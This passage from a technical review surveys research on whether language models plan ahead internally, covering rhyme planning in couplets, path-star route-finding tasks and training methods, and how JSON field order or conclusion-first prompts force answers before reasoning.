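These models seem to carry forward mainly a sound. When Maar and colleagues tried to steer between two words with the same rhyme, "night" and "light", they changed the probability of a word by at most 20 per cent in Gemma2 9B and 50 per cent in Gemma3 27B. Lindsey and colleagues, by contrast, found separate features for "rabbit" and "habit". Maar and colleagues suggest that planning for a specific word may emerge only in larger models.

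### Looking up the rhyme near the end of the line

Hanna and Ameisen examined Qwen-3 models with transcoders and found little planning in their couplets. They tested the models on 985 first lines covering 43 topics. The 14-billion-parameter model produced a full rhyme for about 60 per cent of the lines, or about 80 per cent when matching vowels, as in "craze" and "page", were also counted.

The researchers traced the circuits for up to 100 successful couplets per model, working back from the rhyming word. One couplet was "Fury burns where calm once stayed, / Hope flickers where the shadows laid". The larger models begin a second line like this with little planning. About halfway through this second line, features that signal the approaching end of a line of poetry became active. They caused the model to attend back to the end of the first line, where features for the sound "-ayed" were active.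 Attention brought these sound features into the second line, where they eventually raised the probability of "laid".

Interventions supported this account. When Hanna and Ameisen amplified the features that signal the end of the line, all but the smallest model rhymed more than two tokens early. Sometimes a model rhymed several times, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray". When Hanna and Ameisen pushed these features strongly below zero, the same models rhymed less than 20 per cent of the time, although they had rhymed all of these couplets before the intervention.

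Hanna and Ameisen then tested for planning in both directions. At the end of the first line, they multiplied the features for the original rhyme by −3 and added those for another rhyme at seven times their usual strength. The models with 8 and 14 billion parameters switched to the new rhyme in about 40 per cent of cases, which counts as forward planning by Hanna and Ameisen's definition.

To test for backward planning, they compared the second line a model wrote under steering with its original second line. They removed the last word from both and had the model complete each while they steered it towards the new rhyme. If the model had shaped the steered line to fit that rhyme, it should have produced the rhyme more often from the steered line than from the original. But it produced the new rhyme about equally often from either line. Without steering, it completed the steered lines with the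 original rhyme nearly 60 per cent of the time.

In the two largest models tested, the steered lines departed from the originals sooner than random sampling would explain, so the steering did change the wording. But the new words didn't make the new rhyme easier to reach.

The models showed signs of planning over shorter distances. In a minority of couplets, Qwen-3 14B had features for a particular rhyming word, such as "night", before it wrote a short phrase like "in the night". To see what these features do, Hanna and Ameisen amplified them while the models continued children's stories. This sometimes produced phrases that suited the word, such as "a recurring dream". But even with the 14-billion-parameter model, only about 10 per cent of the continuations were coherent, contained the word and adapted the words before it to fit.

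### A rhyme at the line break that most models don't use

Haiku and the two Gemma models seem to use the line break, but the Qwen-3 circuits go back to the first line's last word. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) compared these two positions in 14 Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models with up to 70 billion parameters.

The first experiments tested whether a probe could predict the last word of a couplet from one hidden state. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 1,200 couplets, and each model tested replaced the second lines with its own. The last word of the model's line came eight tokens after the line break on average.

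In the largest model of each family, the probes predicted this word much better from the last word of the first line and from the line break than from the tokens of the second line. Ma and Rui measured how much more accurate the probes were at the line break than at the first token after it. In Gemma-3, this gap grew from 0.11 with 1 billion parameters to 0.38 with 27 billion. Qwen3 and Llama-3 had no clear gap up to 8 billion parameters, but their largest models did.

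As a control, they tested whether probes could read tokens this far ahead in ordinary text. They had three models continue 1,200 passages from The Pile, a large collection of texts for training language models, and used probes to predict the token a given number of places ahead. Accuracy fell steadily with distance. At eight tokens, probes at every layer of all three models did no better than a baseline based only on how often each token occurs.

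The couplet result therefore doesn't reflect a general ability to read distant tokens from hidden states. It still doesn't establish planning, because a probe that detects "fright" at the end of the first line could infer "night" even if the model hasn't. Ma and Rui point out that attention may carry information about the rhyme to the line break without any later computation using it.

They therefore turned to activation patching. They wrote five pairs of prompts that differed in the last word of the first line, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and "She felt a sudden sense of fear". The second line began "and hoped that" in both. They patched one hidden state from the "fear" version into the "fright" version and had the model finish the line. If the completed line rhymed with "fear", as in "and hoped that someone would appear", the patch had changed the rhyme.

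In Gemma-3-27B, which has 62 layers, patching the last word of the first line in the early layers changed the rhyme, but this patch lost most of its effect around layer 30. Patching the line break began to work at about the same depth, and at layer 33 it changed the rhyme in 63 per cent of completions. Ma and Rui call this a handoff, in which the model relies first on the rhyme word and then on a representation at the line break. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, patching the last word worked at every layer, while patching the line break had almost no effect at any layer.

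They also patched all the layers at one position at once. The table shows the share of completions that used the new rhyme in five of the models.

| Model | Last word of first line | Line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1% | 7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

In the other nine models, too, patching the line break changed the rhyme in at most 7 per cent of completions. The high figure for the last word in Gemma-3-27B is consistent with the handoff, because a patch from the first layer onwards also changes the information that later passes from that word to the line break.

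Ma and Rui traced the handoff to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30. They ranked the heads by how strongly each attends from the line break to the rhyme word. Three heads put at least 95 per cent of their attention on the rhyme word, yet patching these three together had almost no effect. Patching the top five changed the rhyme in 46 per cent of completions. In a stricter version that changed only what the heads had read from the rhyme word, the rate was 57 per cent, about 90 per cent of the rate from patching the complete hidden state. Patching random sets of heads or the MLPs had no effect.

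These rates are imprecise because they come from only five pairs of prompts. The 63 per cent has a 95 per cent confidence interval from 48 to 78, and single pairs ranged from 40 to 90. But a steering experiment with far more prompts supports the same conclusion, with success rates of 85 to 95 per cent when steering at the line break, between layers 30 and 40. This also agrees with Maar and colleagues' result for Gemma3 27B. Ma and Rui didn't test Gemma2 9B, the other model that Maar and colleagues could steer at the line break.

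### Prolepsis and the smallest models

In *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, Jacopin (2026) tried to reproduce the Haiku result in two small open models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. Jacopin uses "prolepsis" for a pattern in which a model commits to a result in its early layers, attention heads carry that result to the output, and no later layer corrects it, even when it is wrong.

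The main experiment used four-line poems that stopped just before the final word. In one, the third line ended in "about" and the fourth read "And found a hidden passage". Jacopin suppressed features for words ending in "-out" and injected one for "around", at each token of the poem in turn. In Gemma, the probability of "around" stayed near 0.00000005 at every position except the last, where it rose to 0.46. In Llama, the intervention also worked at only one position.

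The first version, from April 2026, presented this as a replication of planning in Haiku, but a correction in July narrowed the claim. In Haiku, the intervention worked at the line break, several words before the rhyme, whereas in the two small models it worked at the final token of the prompt, right before the rhyme. An intervention there can change the next word directly, and there are no words in between for a plan to shape. "Early" commitment means early in the layers, so prolepsis is compatible with improvisation. Jacopin also found the pattern when Llama recalled facts, and acknowledges that the lack of correction may be a general property of transformers.

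A follow-up in September, *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026), intervened at the line break before the last line and had the models write that line in full. In Gemma 2 2B, the injected word became the first word of the new line in 703 of 720 samples, but the rhyme did not change. A typical result was "Around the beach he soon found out", which begins with the injected word and ends with the poem's own rhyme. The features had influenced the next token, but their effect was gone by the end of the line.

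The features might have been the wrong ones, since Jacopin selected them by the words they promote, whereas Lindsey and colleagues found theirs by tracing a finished couplet. Jacopin therefore ran a second experiment without features, copying Gemma's complete hidden state at the line break, in every layer, from one poem into another that differed only in the last word of the previous line. The next line took the first poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 cases, compared with 4 without the copying, a difference that could easily be chance. The hidden states at the two line breaks differed, so the position held some information about the word, but Gemma 2 2B made little or no use of it for the rhyme.

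Jacopin also injected randomly chosen features, and most of them had their greatest effect at the final token too. An effect at only one position is therefore weak evidence of a plan when that position is right next to the rhyming word. The Haiku result is stronger evidence because the line break is far from the rhyme.

### Where the disagreement comes from

Maar and colleagues find planning in every model they tested, while Hanna and Ameisen find little planning in couplets. Ma and Rui find a planning site at the line break in only one model. Most of this disagreement comes from how the studies test for planning. A model could rhyme in at least three ways, and the usual interventions don't distinguish between all of them.

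| How the model rhymes | Effect of changing the last word of line one | Effect of changing the line break | Do the middle words lead to the rhyme? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It reads the first line again near the end | New rhyme | None | No |
| It copies the sound to the line break and reads it there near the end | New rhyme | New rhyme | No |
| It chooses an ending at the line break and writes towards it | New rhyme | New rhyme | Yes |

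Changing the last word of the first line gives a new rhyme in all three cases. The hidden state at that position has to represent "brick" because the model has just read it. If steering makes that state resemble the one for "pain", even a model that improvises without any planning will later attend to it and rhyme with "pain" instead. Steering works in all 23 models, so they all use the first line's rhyme, but we could already infer that because they rhyme.

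Changing the line break is more informative because the break has no sound of its own, so if it determines the rhyme, the model must have moved information there. In Gemma-3-27B, five heads copy information from the rhyme word to the line break. They may be copying only the sound, for use at the end of the next line. The patches don't show whether the model has also chosen a word, and Maar and colleagues' limited success in steering between "night" and "light" suggests that it often hasn't. But in Haiku, the features at the line break stood for "rabbit" and "habit", neither of which was in the first line.

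Researchers have to look at the middle of the second line to separate copying from planning, and the studies use different standards for this. Maar and colleagues ask whether a line favours its rhyme over other rhymes. A line can pass even if only its last few words favour the rhyme, as with "enduring sun and rain". Hanna and Ameisen ask whether a line written for a new rhyme suits that rhyme better than the original line does. This test is stricter, but they keep steering the model while it completes both lines, which could hide a modest difference between them.

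The two findings are compatible if most models adjust the last few words but rarely the whole line. Hanna and Ameisen's phrases like "in the night" fit this, as do the two heads in Gemma2 9B that matter mostly towards the end of the line. The effect of "rabbit" on "like" in Haiku is still the strongest evidence for planning over a longer distance.

A smaller dispute is over steering strength. Jacopin objects that Maar and colleagues multiply every vector by 1.5, although by Jacopin's measurements the vectors' lengths range from 4.0 in Llama 3.2 1B to 116.1 in Gemma 2 2B. Maar and colleagues consider the difference between two averages to have a natural scale. If Jacopin is right, the comparisons of how strongly different models plan are unreliable, but the finding that steering works in each model would stand.

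Some of the disagreement may reflect real differences between models. Jacopin estimates that Haiku is a hundred to a thousand times larger than the models in the September study, and several of the studies found that signs of planning increase with size. But size can't be the whole explanation, because Llama-3.1-70B doesn't use the line break and the much smaller Gemma-3-27B does. Tokenization doesn't explain it either. Gemma models have a separate token for the line break, while Qwen and Llama merge it with the comma before it, but the smaller Gemma-3 models also have the separate token and don't use the line break. Ma and Rui leave the cause open. The studies tested only models from 2025 or earlier, not the much stronger models of 2026.

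Whether reading the first line's rhyme when it is needed counts as planning depends partly on the definition. For Hanna and Ameisen, the sound of "stayed" meets the condition for forward planning because it causes "laid" a line later. Ma and Rui describe the same behaviour as conditioning on the rhyme word and reserve "planning site" for positions where a patch redirects the rhyme, although their definition, taken literally, would include the rhyme word itself. For the study of hidden lookahead, it matters more whether the model has computed something that isn't yet in the text. A model that represents "rabbit" at the line break, seven words before writing it, has done so, while a model that looks back at "stayed" is using a word already in the text.

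## Route-finding tasks and what next-token training fails to teach

A model writing a route may have to make its hardest choice first, unlike a model writing a couplet, which can leave the rhyme until the end of the line. If several roads leave the starting point and only one reaches the goal, the model has to choose the right road at the first step. Researchers like such puzzles because they can set exactly how far ahead the model has to look. They can also vary the training to find out when predicting the next token teaches a model to look ahead.

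### A star with one correct arm

The standard puzzle is a path-star graph, in which several arms of equal length leave a start node and never meet again. Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, draws a small one with three arms:

- 4 → 9 → 1 → 3
- 4 → 8 → 2 → 7
- 4 → 5 → 10 → 6

The start is 4 and the goal is 7, so the correct answer is "4 8 2 7". The model gets the start, the goal and the nine links in random order (2–7, 4–5, 1–3, 8–2 and so on) rather than arm by arm.

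The 4 is easy because the prompt gives it. The next node is hard because links lead from 4 to 9, 8 and 5, and those three links don't show which arm ends at 7. The model can find the right node by working backwards from the goal, because the link into 7 comes from 2 and the link into 2 comes from 8. Once it has written the 8, the only link onwards goes to 2, and the only link onwards from 2 goes to 7.

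Each later node therefore takes one lookup, while the first step takes two here and more on longer arms. *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks*, a 2026 paper, points out that this seemingly simple next-token prediction requires a search along the whole arm. If the model instead writes the route from the goal, as "7 2 8 4", every node takes one lookup and the model doesn't need to look ahead, just as when it writes the digits of a sum in reverse.

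### How teacher forcing removes the lesson

*The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) introduced the puzzle to separate two criticisms of next-token prediction. The familiar one is that errors accumulate as a model writes. If each token independently has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, a 200-token answer contains a mistake with probability 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent. This criticism assumes that the model has learned to predict single tokens well, so software that checks the model's output and backtracks could still correct the answer. The second criticism is that training may fail to produce a good next-token predictor in the first place.

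Language models normally learn by teacher forcing. The model predicts each token with the correct earlier tokens already supplied, whatever it would have written itself. For a route $r_1, r_2, \dots$ training maximises

$$\sum_i \log p_\theta(r_i \mid \text{graph}, \text{start}, \text{goal}, r_1, \dots, r_{i-1})$$

In the example, the model is given the 8 when it has to predict the 2, so it only needs to find the link that begins with 8. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues. The shortcut gives the correct node at every step after the first. It doesn't work for the first step because it only follows links outward, and that step requires a search back from the goal. Once the model has learned the shortcut, it learns nothing more from the later nodes and has to learn the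 whole search from the first step alone.

That is difficult because a partly correct search is no better than a guess. Suppose the search takes *l* steps and training could fill each step with any of |*C*| simple operations. Only one of the |*C*|^*l* combinations is right, and a single wrong step makes the search end at an arbitrary node. With ten operations and four steps there are 10,000 combinations, and getting three of the four steps right produces no useful feedback. Bachmann and Nagarajan prove under simplifying assumptions that learning then takes time exponential in *l*. *The Belief State Transformer* (2024) makes the related argument that once a model has perfected the shortcut, finding the right arm is at least as hard as learning parity (whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones), which gradient-based training is notoriously bad at.

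The experiments fit this explanation. Bachmann and Nagarajan trained a small transformer from scratch, fine-tuned the large version of GPT-2, and trained Mamba, a recurrent model, on 200,000 graphs each. The models fitted the training data perfectly, but on new graphs of the same shape and size they found the right route only about as often as they would have by guessing, 50 per cent of the time with two arms and 20 per cent with five.

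Two further tests showed that the models went wrong in choosing the first step. When given a random neighbour of the start node, they nearly always followed that arm to its end, whether or not it led to the goal. When only the first step was scored, their accuracy was again close to one divided by the number of arms. The same kinds of model learned the puzzle easily when they had to write the route backwards from the goal.

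### Teacherless training

Bachmann and Nagarajan then kept the forward order but removed the shortcut. In teacherless training, the target is still the correct route, but identical dummy tokens replace the earlier nodes in the input, so the model has to work out every node from the graph, the start and the goal.

Predicting the later nodes now helps the model learn to find the route. Finding the node just before the goal takes one lookup, finding the one before that takes two, and so on back to the first step. A model can learn the short searches and build the long one from them. In one run of the large GPT-2 on graphs with five arms, accuracy rose earlier for the later nodes, as expected if the model learned backwards from the goal.

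By Frydenlund's count, teacherless training solved the puzzle in 5 of the 15 reported experiments. In most of the others, the model could not even fit its training data. The successes show that a transformer can learn the first step without the shortcut, but removing the shortcut was often not enough.

### When ordinary training succeeds

Frydenlund reproduced the failure with two million training graphs and then trained models to predict only the first step. These models also failed, although they had no later nodes on which to learn the shortcut. The first step is therefore too hard to learn alone, and the shortcut does harm by keeping models from learning to search as they predict the later nodes, rather than by displacing a search they would have learned from the first step. Frydenlund also proved that an ordinary transformer can represent a correct solution, so the difficulty lies in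 learning it.

A follow-up, Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, found several changes to the training data that let small transformers learn the puzzle with standard teacher forcing:

- hiding some of the earlier nodes on the route, or replacing them with random ones
- training on branching trees and testing on stars
- naming a random node on the arm as the goal, instead of always the last one
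- mixing arms of different lengths

All of these give the model some shorter searches. If the goal is two links from the start, the model needs only one lookup, and it can extend what it learns to longer arms. Frydenlund concludes that models need such easier cases and that blocking the shortcut is unnecessary. Mixing arm lengths helps even though it leaves the shortcut fully available.

None of the methods worked well with longer or more numerous arms, and the tests went no further than 5 arms and 15 nodes per arm. The random-goal method also depended on the experimental setup. It succeeded in only 3 of 20 runs with a fixed data set, more possible node names and the question placed after the graph, as in the original experiments.

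Frydenlund further argues that planning isn't what makes the puzzle hard. In one experiment, the model first had to write a list pairing each arm's first node with its last. It could identify and sort the first nodes, but it could not find the end of an arm from its first node, even though following an arm outwards involves no choice. Only 4 of 80 runs learned the puzzle this way. The hard part seems to be following a chain of links without writing them down. An early token can require this kind of unwritten computation, whether or not one calls it planning.

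The disagreement matters more for ordinary text. Bachmann and Nagarajan conjecture that teacher forcing could stop models from learning to write good stories. A novel may present a conflict, then a backstory, then a resolution that uses the backstory, so its author has to settle the backstory before writing the conflict. A model that is always given the first two parts in training could learn to write a fitting resolution without learning how to set one up. They did not test this. Frydenlund doubts that the problem carries over, because small changes to the puzzle make it learnable and few natural tasks have their structure scrambled so thoroughly. Claude 3.5 Haiku also prepares rhymes a line in advance, which is evidence against a strong version of the conjecture.

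### The factorization curse

Kitouni and colleagues explain the failure through the order in which a model learns to split up the probability of a text. They say a model suffers from the "factorization curse" if, for some order σ that differs from the training order σ₀,

$$\prod_t p_\theta(x_{\sigma(t)} \mid x_{\sigma(<t)}) \neq \prod_t p_\theta(x_{\sigma_0(t)} \mid x_{\sigma_0(<t)})$$

By the chain rule, the products of the conditional probabilities for the two token orders should be equal. As with the keys and values, a model trained from left to right learns to predict 2 from 8, but the first step requires it to predict 8 from 2, which it does not learn.

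They tested three kinds of training on stars with two arms. Left-to-right training reached 50 per cent. Adding reversed copies of the training sequences gave 49 per cent, so seeing the sequences in both directions was not enough. Training the model to fill in gaps of every size, which had also solved their key-and-value task, reached 100 per cent.

This result doesn't show whether Kitouni and colleagues or Frydenlund have the better explanation. Training a model to fill random gaps teaches it to predict in many orders, but it also weakens the shortcut and creates easier search problems, since the model sometimes sees later nodes when it has to predict earlier ones.

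Diffusion models learn to fill gaps in the same way. In *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (2026), several reached near-perfect accuracy on stars with five arms by filling in the route backwards from the goal. But some training runs stagnated, so even these models don't always learn the easy order.

### How many hidden steps a model can learn

In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) measured the longest arm a model can search within one forward pass. They asked only for the first node on the correct arm, which rules out the shortcut. They define the depth *m* as the number of nodes on an arm after the start, so the star above has a depth of 3. They call *m* the number of planning steps, although tracing back from the goal to the first node takes only *m* − 1 lookups. They left out depth 2, where the answer is the node next to the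 goal.

Each model trained on graphs of a single depth, so it had no easier cases to build on. Xu and colleagues counted a depth as reached if the model beat guessing, under a very strict significance test, on graphs with 2, 3, 4, 5 or 10 arms. A model can pass this test and still make many mistakes.

| Model | Preparation | Greatest depth |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer with 1.6 million parameters | Trained from scratch | 3 |
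| Qwen 2.5-7B | Fine-tuned | 3 |
| Qwen3-32B and GPT-4o | Fine-tuned | 5 |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning switched off | No examples in the prompt | 5 |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning switched off | A few examples in the prompt | 7 |

The small transformer's success at depth 3 qualifies the earlier reports of complete failure. The smallest stars used by Bachmann and Nagarajan, and by Frydenlund, have a depth of 4, one step deeper than this transformer could learn.

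Increasing model size mainly raised the number of arms a model could handle. The small transformer failed with ten arms at depth 3, while Qwen 2.5-7B solved that case perfectly but failed at depth 4 regardless of the number of arms. Adding layers or attention heads to the small transformer did not help it search deeper.

Xu and colleagues distinguish discovering a search method from carrying it out. During training, models first learned to name any neighbour of the start node, which is only as accurate as guessing among them. They then learned the backward search at manageable depths, but never did at greater depths, where the small transformer memorised its training graphs instead.

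But models that had learned the search on shallower graphs could apply it to deeper ones. The best fine-tuned models still beat guessing at depth 8, whereas models trained directly on depths 6, 7 or 8 never did. The network can therefore carry out a longer search than it can learn from the final answer alone.

When Xu and colleagues taught models to write out the backward search before answering, the models solved graphs of depth 20 after only 20 training updates. By gradually removing the written steps during training, they also got the small transformer to search two-arm graphs perfectly up to depth 6 in its hidden states. They contrast their results with earlier work by Saparov and colleagues, in which small transformers trained on a mixture of easy and hard searches managed at least 15 steps in one pass. Saparov's result agrees with Frydenlund's finding that training lacks easier cases.

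There is also a limit to how deep a search the model can carry out. When the researchers tested Qwen 2.5-7B at depths beyond those in its training, in 95 per cent of its errors it chose a node on the correct arm but too far from the start. It had evidently begun tracing back from the goal and stopped too soon.

The figures for commercial models are less certain. OpenAI doesn't offer fine-tuning for GPT-5.4, which dates from March 2026, so its depth of 7 is a lower bound on what it could learn. Cost also limited how much data the researchers could use to fine-tune GPT-4o. Stars contain no partial clues, so a model might look further ahead in tasks that do. The figures count steps in one kind of search and don't translate directly into steps of arithmetic or argument.

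### Training on several tokens ahead

In multi-token prediction, a model has extra outputs that predict tokens further on. With *k* outputs, the loss at position *t* is

$$-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log p_{\theta,j}(x_{t+j} \mid x_{\le t})$$

In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used the extra outputs only in training, and the finished model wrote one token at a time. On two-arm stars of depth 4, accuracy with ordinary training stayed at 50 per cent however much data they supplied. Training the model to predict one extra token raised accuracy to 100 per cent with 500,000 examples.

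To test whether multi-token training helps only by blocking the shortcut, they built a puzzle without one, a binary tree in which the route forks at every node. On this puzzle, next-token training improved with more data and larger models, but multi-token training still did better in most settings.

Huang and colleagues' explanation uses a small star graph with the links 3–7, 6–0, 7–2 and 3–6, where the start is 3 and the goal is 0. The route is "3 6 0". At the 3, the ordinary output has to predict 6, and the extra output has to predict 0. Predicting 0 is easy because the prompt names the goal, and learning to do it teaches the first layer to attend to the 0. The second layer can then find the 6 by looking up which node links to 0. Without the extra output, neither layer gets a useful training signal until the other has learned its step. Huang and colleagues prove this for a simplified two-layer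 transformer, and they found similar attention patterns in an eight-layer model trained on larger stars.

The benefit varied on other tasks. With seven outputs, accuracy on logical formulas with three variables per clause rose from 10.4 to 87.5 per cent. On Countdown, where the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, accuracy rose only from 60.3 to 64.9 per cent.

Rearranged training data can teach a model something similar. In *Looking beyond the next token*, Thankaraj, Jiang and colleagues (2025) changed some training examples by inserting a copy of part of the later route before the first step, between two special markers. In the star above, the model would see the 2 before it had to predict the 8. On stars of depth 4, models trained this way found the right route every time, even with 20 arms and without writing anything between markers, whereas ordinarily trained models did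 so 5 per cent of the time.

On longer routes with two arms, the same training left accuracy at or near 50 per cent when the model wrote the route in the ordinary way. The better of two versions reached 91 per cent when the model first wrote a piece of the later route between the markers, which moved part of the hidden lookahead into the text.

### Latent lookahead

*Thinking into the Future* gives the model more hidden computation before it outputs a token. A small Sudoku shows why this is needed. The first blank could hold 1 or 3, but a later blank in the same row can only hold 3, so the first must be 1. A model filling the grid from left to right has to write the first number before it reaches the blank that rules out 3.

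The method, latent lookahead, works as follows:

1. At a chosen position, usually right after the question, the software takes the model's final hidden state and feeds it back as the next input, without choosing a token.
2. It repeats this τ times, which adds τ latent positions to the context.
3. In a last pass, the latent positions attend to each other in both directions, so the first one can use information from the later ones.
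4. The software reads the next token from the first latent position, and the model continues writing.

In training, the latent position *j* steps ahead has to predict the token *j* places ahead. For a single starting position *i*, with latent states $z_1, \dots, z_\tau$, the total loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{next token}} - \sum_{j=1}^{\tau} \log p_\theta(x_{i+j} \mid x_{\le i}, z_1, \dots, z_\tau)$$

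The researchers trained two-layer transformers from scratch and compared them with ordinary models and with models that received the same number of "pause" tokens, which add room for computation but no training signal about future tokens. In ProsQA, one of the tasks, the model receives a network of links and must identify which of two nodes a starting node connects to.

| Task | Ordinary training | Pause tokens | Latent lookahead |
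|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 Sudoku | 78.0% | 86.0% | 93.5% |
| 9×9 Sudoku | 12.5% | 12.5% | 35.5% |
| ProsQA | 80.5% | 82.5% | 91.8% |
| Mazes | 18.5% | 19.5% | 21.5% |

The gains on Sudoku and ProsQA are substantial, but the gain on mazes may be due to chance. The test set held 200 mazes (5 per cent of 4,000), so the gain over ordinary training comes to six mazes.

Extra layers did not produce the same gain. An ordinary model with 32 layers solved 80 per cent of the small Sudokus. Extra passes without the training on future tokens did help, but less than the full method. Latent lookahead lets the model run many passes before it writes, which increases its opaque serial depth but doesn't extend the lookahead within a single pass.

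The method helped little when added to models already trained on large amounts of text. The 1-billion-parameter model OLMo 2 improved from 38 to at most 39 per cent on school maths problems, and a small Qwen 2.5 model showed no improvement on Sudoku. The researchers suggest that such models may already have learned some lookahead. They ran each experiment only once, so small differences could be due to chance.

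### Would reinforcement learning create more pressure to plan?

In reinforcement learning, a model writes its own answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. This might encourage planning more than teacher forcing does, because the model has to choose the first step itself and loses the reward for the whole route if it chooses the wrong arm.

The path-star puzzle shows why this may not help. In a basic form of reinforcement learning called policy gradient, with a reward *R* of 1 for a correct route and 0 otherwise, the loss for a route that the model has written is

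$$\ell = -R \sum_i \log p_\theta(r_i \mid \text{graph}, \text{start}, \text{goal}, r_1, \dots, r_{i-1})$$

Wrong routes drop out of the loss, and for correct routes the loss is the same as in teacher forcing. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) state this equivalence as a theorem in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*. A star graph has only one correct route, so the model would learn from the same text that teacher forcing supplies, but only when it happened to guess the right arm. Penalties for wrong routes would also show that an arm was wrong, but not how to find the right one.

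*The Depth Ceiling* gives a second reason for doubt. Its models had to produce only the first node, with no correct steps supplied before it, and still failed beyond a modest depth. Removing teacher forcing doesn't give a model easier cases from which to learn the search.

Wang and colleagues did find that reinforcement learning improved route-finding, in a different kind of task. They trained a one-layer transformer on routes through a single network of 100 nodes, which the model had to store in its weights, and tested it on new pairs of start and goal. Supervised training made the model reproduce how often each node came next in the data, given the current node and the goal. Policy gradient did better, which they attribute to exploration, because the model kept finding correct routes missing from the data and so had more examples to learn from. They did not measure hidden lookahead. With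 policy gradient, the model's routes also became less varied during training, even after it reached perfect accuracy on the training pairs.

Reinforcement learning may even reduce the need for hidden planning by teaching a model to write down its steps. Xu and colleagues avoided reinforcement learning because it usually leaves room for written reasoning. In *How reinforcement learning after next-token prediction facilitates learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues analyse how it improves on next-token training when the data mix short and long chains of thought for the same task, such as parity. Any gain in that setting involves written reasoning.

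The conjecture is more plausible for open-ended writing, where a model can choose among many acceptable routes. Under teacher forcing, the model always continues from beginnings that the original text successfully completed. Under reinforcement learning, it also reaches dead ends that follow from its own beginnings, and training can make those beginnings rarer. The model could learn to avoid them by looking ahead, or simply by preferring safe openings that leave many endings possible. None of these studies ran the experiment needed to distinguish the two explanations, which would train the same model with both methods, prevent written reasoning, and compare what its hidden states contain before the first token that commits it to a route.

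## Formats that ask for the answer before the working

In everyday use, the format people ask for often makes the first step as hard as it is in a route-finding puzzle, where the difficulty comes from the puzzle itself. Many business reports open with their conclusion, many programs require a verdict near the start of a record, and tests of language models often require only the answer. Unless the model has first reasoned in hidden text, it has to produce the answer from its forward passes over the prompt, as it does with the first digit of a sum.

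### Records with a fixed order of fields

Programs that call language models usually need data rather than prose. They often request JSON, a text format for records with named fields, and supply a schema that lists the fields. The provider's software can enforce the schema by blocking every token that would break it. The model still writes the record from left to right, so it has to work out the value of whichever field comes first before writing anything else.

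Suppose a company repays travel expenses of up to $200 per trip, and a model has to check a claim with receipts for $84, $67 and $52. The record could put the verdict first:

```json
{
  "verdict": "over limit",
  "total": 203,
  "receipts": [84, 67, 52]
}
```

Or it could put the verdict last:

```json
{
  "receipts": [84, 67, 52],
  "total": 203,
  "verdict": "over limit"
}
```

In the first record, the model has to add up the receipts and compare the sum with 200 before it writes "over". A rough estimate isn't enough, because the total would be $199 if the last receipt were for $48. In the second record, the model copies the three amounts, adds them, and then compares the total, which is already in the text, with 200. A program that looks up fields by name treats the two records as identical, so a developer may never notice that one is harder to write.

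The order also depends on the provider's software. According to documentation quoted in the forum post *Does Gemini OpenAI-Compatible Mode Structured Outputs Preserve Key Ordering?*, OpenAI's software outputs fields in the schema's order, while Google's sorts them alphabetically by default. Under an alphabetical rule, a model writes "answer" before "reasoning" but "verdict" after it, so the name a developer gives the answer field can determine whether the model reasons first. Google's software now keeps the schema's order for Gemini 2.5 and later models, according to the company's *Improving Structured Outputs in the Gemini API* (2025).

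Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, a guide for developers, gives a similar rule, except that required fields come before optional ones. So if a developer puts an optional "reasoning" field ahead of a required "verdict", Claude writes the verdict first. Anthropic advises developers to mark every field as required if the order matters, or to allow for the change when reading the output. The second option doesn't help here, because by then the model has written its verdict without the reasoning.

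The providers' examples use both orders. In OpenAI's *structured outputs* guide, a maths tutor's record lists the steps before the final answer. In Anthropic's guide, an invoice record lists the total before the individual items. That order is harmless here because the $500 total appears on the invoice, so the model only has to copy it. If the total were missing, the model would have to add up two widgets at $150 each and a $200 setup fee before listing any of them.

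A model can also commit to a verdict before it reaches a verdict field. Google's announcement includes a content moderation schema in which spam records begin with a "reason" field and all other records begin with a "summary" field. The model has already classified the content when it writes the first field name, so any reason it gives comes after the decision, even though the schema seems to put the reason first.

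### Conclusions first in prose

Instructions about style can have a similar effect. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) describes a case from InterviewMate, a program that coaches people during job interviews. The test question was whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there.

Jo first used a ten-line prompt that told Claude Sonnet 4.6 to set out the situation, the task, the action and the result, in that order. The model answered correctly in all 20 trials and in all 100 trials of a repeat. InterviewMate's own prompt had more than 60 lines, which included the same instruction and others such as "Lead with specifics". With this prompt, the model answered correctly in none of 20 trials for one user profile and in 6 of 20 for another. One reply began with "Short answer: Walk." and followed it with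 reasoning that showed the car has to be at the car wash.

Jo attributes the failures to conclusion-first instructions, but the prompts also differed in length, in the role they gave the model and in many other ways. For the first profile, none of the 20 replies mentioned that the car has to be at the car wash, so the correct reasoning was missing even after the conclusion. The early conclusion may have steered the rest of the reply, or the long prompt may have distracted the model from the problem. A test that changed only the order of conclusion and reasoning would distinguish these explanations.

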